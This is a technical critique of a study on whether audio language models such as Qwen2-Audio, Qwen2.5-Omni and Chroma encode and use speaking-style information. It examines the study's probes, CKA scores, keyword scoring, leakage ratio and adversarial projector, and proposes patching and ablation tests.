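Whisper's CKA between styles stays at 0.92 to 1.00 in every layer, even as probe accuracy rises above 80%. A constant shift for each style would explain both results, as in the earlier three-sentence example. Style differences that vary from sentence to sentence would also explain them, if they lie along directions with too little variance to affect CKA.

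A researcher could easily tell these explanations apart by computing each style's average shift from default speech in the training speakers, subtracting it from the test speaker's recordings, and rerunning the original probe. If a constant shift explains the result, accuracy should fall close to chance. If accuracy stays high, the probe must be using something other than a shift that speakers share.

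Koduru and colleagues correctly conclude from Whisper that a high CKA doesn't mean the style information is absent. Elsewhere, they treat a low CKA as evidence that a layer separates the styles. In Chroma's encoder, CKA falls from about 0.65 to between 0.03 and 0.06 in layers 20 to 31, which they call the largest separation of styles in the study. But a lower CKA between styles doesn't imply that a classifier can tell them apart, as the swapped vectors in the same example showed. The probe shows that Chroma's encoder separates styles, and the low CKA adds no independent support.

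Scores this close to zero are surprising because the encoder has to represent the same words in both styles. A few very large activation entries might dominate the comparison. Recomputing CKA after rescaling every entry would show whether they do.

### Chroma's recovery and the probe ceiling

The linear probe's accuracy rises from 57.2% at the start of Chroma's Backbone to 79.9% twelve layers later. Koduru and colleagues suggest that the Backbone receives activations in which the style has "collapsed" and partly reconstructs it from context. But every sentence occurs in all seven styles, so the words can't supply the missing information, and any context the Backbone used must have carried information about the sound.

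By the data-processing inequality, that information must have entered the Backbone somewhere. It could have been in the averaged activations at the start, in a form the probe couldn't read, or at positions left out of the average, from which attention later copied it. It could also have come directly from the reference clip, if the researchers used the test recording itself as the voice to imitate. Using the same reference clip for every recording would rule out this last possibility.

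The first possibility would contradict the paper's claim that its linear probes are close to the limit of what any probe could decode. The evidence for that claim is a comparison with a small neural network, which scored 55.7% at the start of the Backbone. If the later 79.9% came from the same activations, both probes missed much of the information there, and their agreement is weak evidence of how much there was.

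The authors also support the ceiling by noting that fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 reach roughly 70–80% on other seven-class emotion tasks. Nguyen and colleagues provide a closer comparison on Expresso. They fine-tuned the same kind of model to distinguish all 26 of the corpus's styles, and it classified the read recordings with 92.5% accuracy. Part of its advantage comes from knowing the speakers' voices, because it had trained on the same four speakers. Still, the ceiling could be well above 85%.

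Chroma's profile has a larger gap, because the study probed none of the 36 layers in the Reasoner's language model. The researchers skipped them because CKA between styles was 0.98 or higher throughout, from which they infer that the language model never receives information about style. Their own result for Whisper shows why this doesn't follow. Chroma's text answers, which the Reasoner writes, also varied with style far more than chance would allow. The layers the study probed after the encoder belong to the speech generator, which plays no part in writing the text, so the profile's fall and recovery can't explain why Chroma describes tone badly.

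### How the study scored the answers

To test whether models use the information, the researchers asked each one what the person was saying and to describe the tone briefly. The prompt gave seven example tones, including "neutral" and "whispering". A program then searched each reply for keywords and assigned it to one of ten tones, or to "other" if it found none.

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
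|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 1.0% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
| Default | 54.2% | 66.6% | 28.6% |
| Enunciated | 46.6% | 52.2% | 36.8% |
| Happy | 13.6% | 44.0% | 19.4% |
| Laughing | 17.4% | 85.1% | 51.2% |
| Sad | 3.8% | 30.4% | 1.7% |
| Whispered | 1.2% | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| Average | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |

The question may lead the model to repeat the spoken words, so the program may mistake an emotion word in the transcription for the speaker's tone. Suppose a model replies that the speaker whispers "I am really, really happy". The program uses the first match, and "happy" comes before "whisper" in the published list, so it would probably record the tone as happy.

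This could affect one of the paper's checks. Only seven sentences received the same tone from all three models across all seven readings, including "Happy reading!" and "I am really, really happy." The paper presents this as validation of its measure, because explicit emotion words should dominate the answers. But the same result would appear if the models merely repeated those words. Asking about the tone in a separate question would remove the problem.

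It is unclear how the paper scored enunciated speech. The keyword list has no entry for it, yet the table reports accuracies of 37% to 52%. Most likely, "neutral" counted as correct for both default and enunciated speech. If so, a model that always answered "neutral" would score 28.6%, more than Qwen2-Audio and Chroma achieved, and the paper's chance level of 14.3% would be the wrong baseline.

Some errors come from word choice. Qwen2.5-Omni described some sad readings as sleepy, which the program counts as wrong even though the model had evidently responded to the slow, quiet delivery. This problem doesn't affect the probe, because it was trained on the seven labels. Part of this model's gap between 85% and 54% therefore comes from differences in vocabulary.

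### The leakage ratio

Koduru and colleagues also use normalised mutual information (NMI) to measure whether a model's answers depend more on the words or on the style. NMI is the mutual information between two labels divided by a measure of how varied the labels are, usually the average of their entropies. It is 0 when the labels are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. The names of the labels don't affect the score, so an answer of "sleepy" for every sad reading would count as informative.

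The leakage ratio compares the two dependencies:

leakage ratio = NMI(tone, text) / (NMI(tone, text) + NMI(tone, style))

For Qwen2-Audio it is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056) = 0.977, and for Qwen2.5-Omni it is 0.1399 / (0.1399 + 0.3740) = 0.272.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI of tone and text | 0.2335 | 0.1399 | 0.2542 |
| NMI of tone and style | 0.0056 | 0.3740 | 0.0469 |
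| Leakage ratio | 0.977 | 0.272 | 0.844 |
| Leakage ratio with seven text clusters | 0.787 | 0.020 | 0.318 |
| Sentences with the same tone in all styles | 30.5% | 0.6% | 19.9% |

NMI with style is a fairer measure than accuracy for comparing the models' answers with the probes. A probe that is right 83% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other styles, has an NMI of about 0.61. The NMI is 0.374 for Qwen2.5-Omni's answers and 0.006 for Qwen2-Audio's. Both models' answers therefore contain less information about style than a probe can recover, and the gap is far larger for Qwen2-Audio.

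The leakage ratio is less reliable, because each of the roughly 1,500 sentences has only around seven recordings. Suppose a model ignored the audio and flipped a coin to choose between "neutral" and "happy". Seven flips never split evenly, so every sentence would seem to favour one answer. The estimated mutual information between tone and text would be about 0.11 bits, though the true value is zero. For style, with about 1,500 recordings in each category, the estimate would be only about 0.0004 bits. The leakage ratio would be about 0.99, so the random answers would appear to depend almost entirely on the words.

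Having so many sentences inflates the ratio, so the authors grouped them by shared words into seven clusters, to match the number of styles. The ratio fell to 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.020 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The order of the models stayed the same, which the authors take as confirmation.

But the clustered results undermine their division of the models into "content-driven" and "acoustic-driven". Chroma's score falls from 0.844 to 0.318, so its answers now seem to depend more on style than on content. Since the grouping doesn't affect the NMI with style, we can also derive the NMI with content, which is about 0.021 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.022 for Chroma and 0.008 for Qwen2.5-Omni. By this measure, Chroma depends on content as much as Qwen2-Audio does and differs from it only in responding more to style.

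The clusters probably understate the role of the words. They group sentences by vocabulary, so "I love this weather" and "I hate this weather" could fall in the same cluster. Grouping sentences by the tone a text-only model assigns them would be a better test.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that Qwen2-Audio follows the words. Judging by its scores on default and enunciated speech, it answers "neutral" about half of the time. If it did so regardless of the sentence, it would call all seven readings of a sentence neutral less than 1% of the time. It gave the same answer for all seven readings of 30.5% of the sentences. It labeled "Go to hell!" angry or disgusted in six of the seven styles and generally labeled a weather forecast neutral. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* tested audio models on 2,000 synthetic examples in which the words contradict the delivery, and those models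 also tended to follow the words.

### The adversarial projector

Koduru and colleagues then tried to make Qwen2-Audio respond more to style by retraining its projector, a single linear map with about five million parameters, while keeping the rest of the model frozen. They attached two classifiers to the projector's averaged output, one for the seven styles and one for 20 clusters of sentences. They used the training signal from the style classifier as usual, but reversed the signal from the sentence classifier to train the projector to make the clusters harder to recognise.

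The training worked on its own terms. The style classifier reached 93.3% accuracy, though its test set shared speakers with the training data. Accuracy for content ended between 14% and 22%, compared with 5% by chance. However, the model's answers got slightly worse. Its accuracy on tone fell from 19.7% to 18.0%, and the NMI with style fell from 0.006 to 0.004. The leakage ratio barely changed, from 0.977 to 0.979. For laughing speech, accuracy fell from 17.4% to 0.4%.

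A linear map can sometimes separate style from content even if the two share dimensions in the encoder's activations, so the paper is wrong to conclude that none can. Suppose an activation has two entries, where the first is style plus content and the second is content alone. Style and content share the first entry, but subtracting the second entry from it is a linear map that returns only style.

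The study's own probes are also linear maps. They reduce each activation vector to seven scores, which identify the style about 82% of the time for unseen speakers. Seven scores can't carry much of a sentence's content, so a linear map can extract most of the style and drop most of the content. It may still be impossible to remove all of the content without losing some style, but one failed training run is not enough evidence of that either.

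A simpler explanation is that the frozen language model couldn't use the new projector's output. It had been trained with the old projector, and the new training included no language-modelling objective to keep the two projectors' outputs similar. Training with the classifiers favoured any output that separated styles, even if the language model couldn't use it. Fine-tuning on CREMA-ASIS more than doubled Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on vocal emotion without replacing its linear projector, which suggests that a linear projector isn't the obstacle.

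### Training objective and other differences

According to the paper, the training objective is the main reason Qwen2.5-Omni responds to speaking style and Qwen2-Audio doesn't. Qwen2-Audio learned only to predict text, while Omni also learned to generate speech, which requires a tone of voice. The paper describes the two models as otherwise nearly identical, so that comparing them isolates the effect of the objective.

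The developers' reports show many more differences. Chu and colleagues built Qwen2-Audio on the older language model Qwen-7B, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni starts from Qwen2.5 (*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*). Omni's encoder attends to the audio in blocks of two seconds instead of all at once, and Omni's second training stage added 300 billion tokens of audio-related data as well as images and video. The two models also have different projectors. Any of these differences could affect how a model responds to tone, and so could the instructions it was trained to follow.

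The probe results don't fit well either with the explanation that learning to speak preserved style in the language model. That explanation predicts that Omni would retain style better than Qwen2-Audio, but probe accuracy falls from 81% to 74% in Omni's language model and hardly changes in Qwen2-Audio's. Omni's advantage seems to come from how it uses the information, at least at the positions the study examined. The size of the advantage also depends on the test. On MELD, where the words often help, the Qwen team reports 57.0% accuracy for Omni and 55.3% for Qwen2-Audio.

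Chroma is the strongest evidence against the explanation. Koduru and colleagues attribute its poor answers to training that preserved style for voice cloning but not for text. However, Chen and colleagues kept the Reasoner frozen while they trained the speech generator, so training for voice cloning can't have changed the Reasoner's answers. The Reasoner is based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a smaller member of the same family as Omni, according to the model card for FlashLabs' *Chroma-4B*. Two language models with closely related training averaged 53.7% and 22.6% on the same questions. Model size or the way each model responds to this prompt may explain the difference, but a contrast between learning to speak and learning only text doesn't.

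A better way to test the effect of a training objective is to change it within one model. In a follow-up paper, *Subliminal Prosody Learning*, Koduru, Alharthi and colleagues trained a few layers of Qwen2.5-Omni to classify emotion, then probed the layers they had left unchanged. Probe accuracy in those layers rose by 32 points on average. It rose by 22 points in Audio Flamingo 3 and 13.6 in MOSS-Audio. These results show that a training objective can make emotion much easier to decode throughout a model. It is still unknown whether learning to generate speech has the same effect, or whether the models' answers improve along with probe accuracy.

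### Interventions that would settle the question

The first step is to probe each layer of Qwen2-Audio at the last text position before its answer. If the probes can't detect style there, attention probably never carries it over from the audio positions. If they can, the information reaches that position but the model doesn't express it. The study's existing recordings are enough for this test.

The researcher would then test the result by patching, copying the activation at the last text position from a whispered reading into the run on a default reading of the same sentence by the same speaker. In Qwen2.5-Omni, which recognises whispering 94% of the time, the patch should change the answer to "whispering" from some layer onwards, which shows the layer by which the information has reached that position. In Qwen2-Audio, the same patch would usually leave the answer unchanged, because even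 the whispered run rarely produces "whispering".

Ablation suits Omni better than Qwen2-Audio. If Omni relies on the directions that distinguish the seven styles (there are at most six), erasing them should make its answers stop following the voice. Qwen2-Audio's answers hardly follow the voice even without ablation, so there is almost no effect to remove. Amplifying the style directions at the audio positions is a more useful test for that model. If amplification makes it answer "whispering" for whispered speech, and changes of the same size along random directions don't, the language model can use the information but normally receives too weak a signal. If its answers don't change at any strength that leaves the transcription intact, the model probably needs further training to connect the signal to its answers.

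Testing the role of the training objective requires training two copies of one model on the same recordings, with the speech-generation objective switched on in only one. A much easier check is to ask Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the study's question. If FlashLabs left its weights unchanged, it should describe tone as badly as Chroma does, and the remaining difference from the 7B version would have to come from something other than voice cloning.
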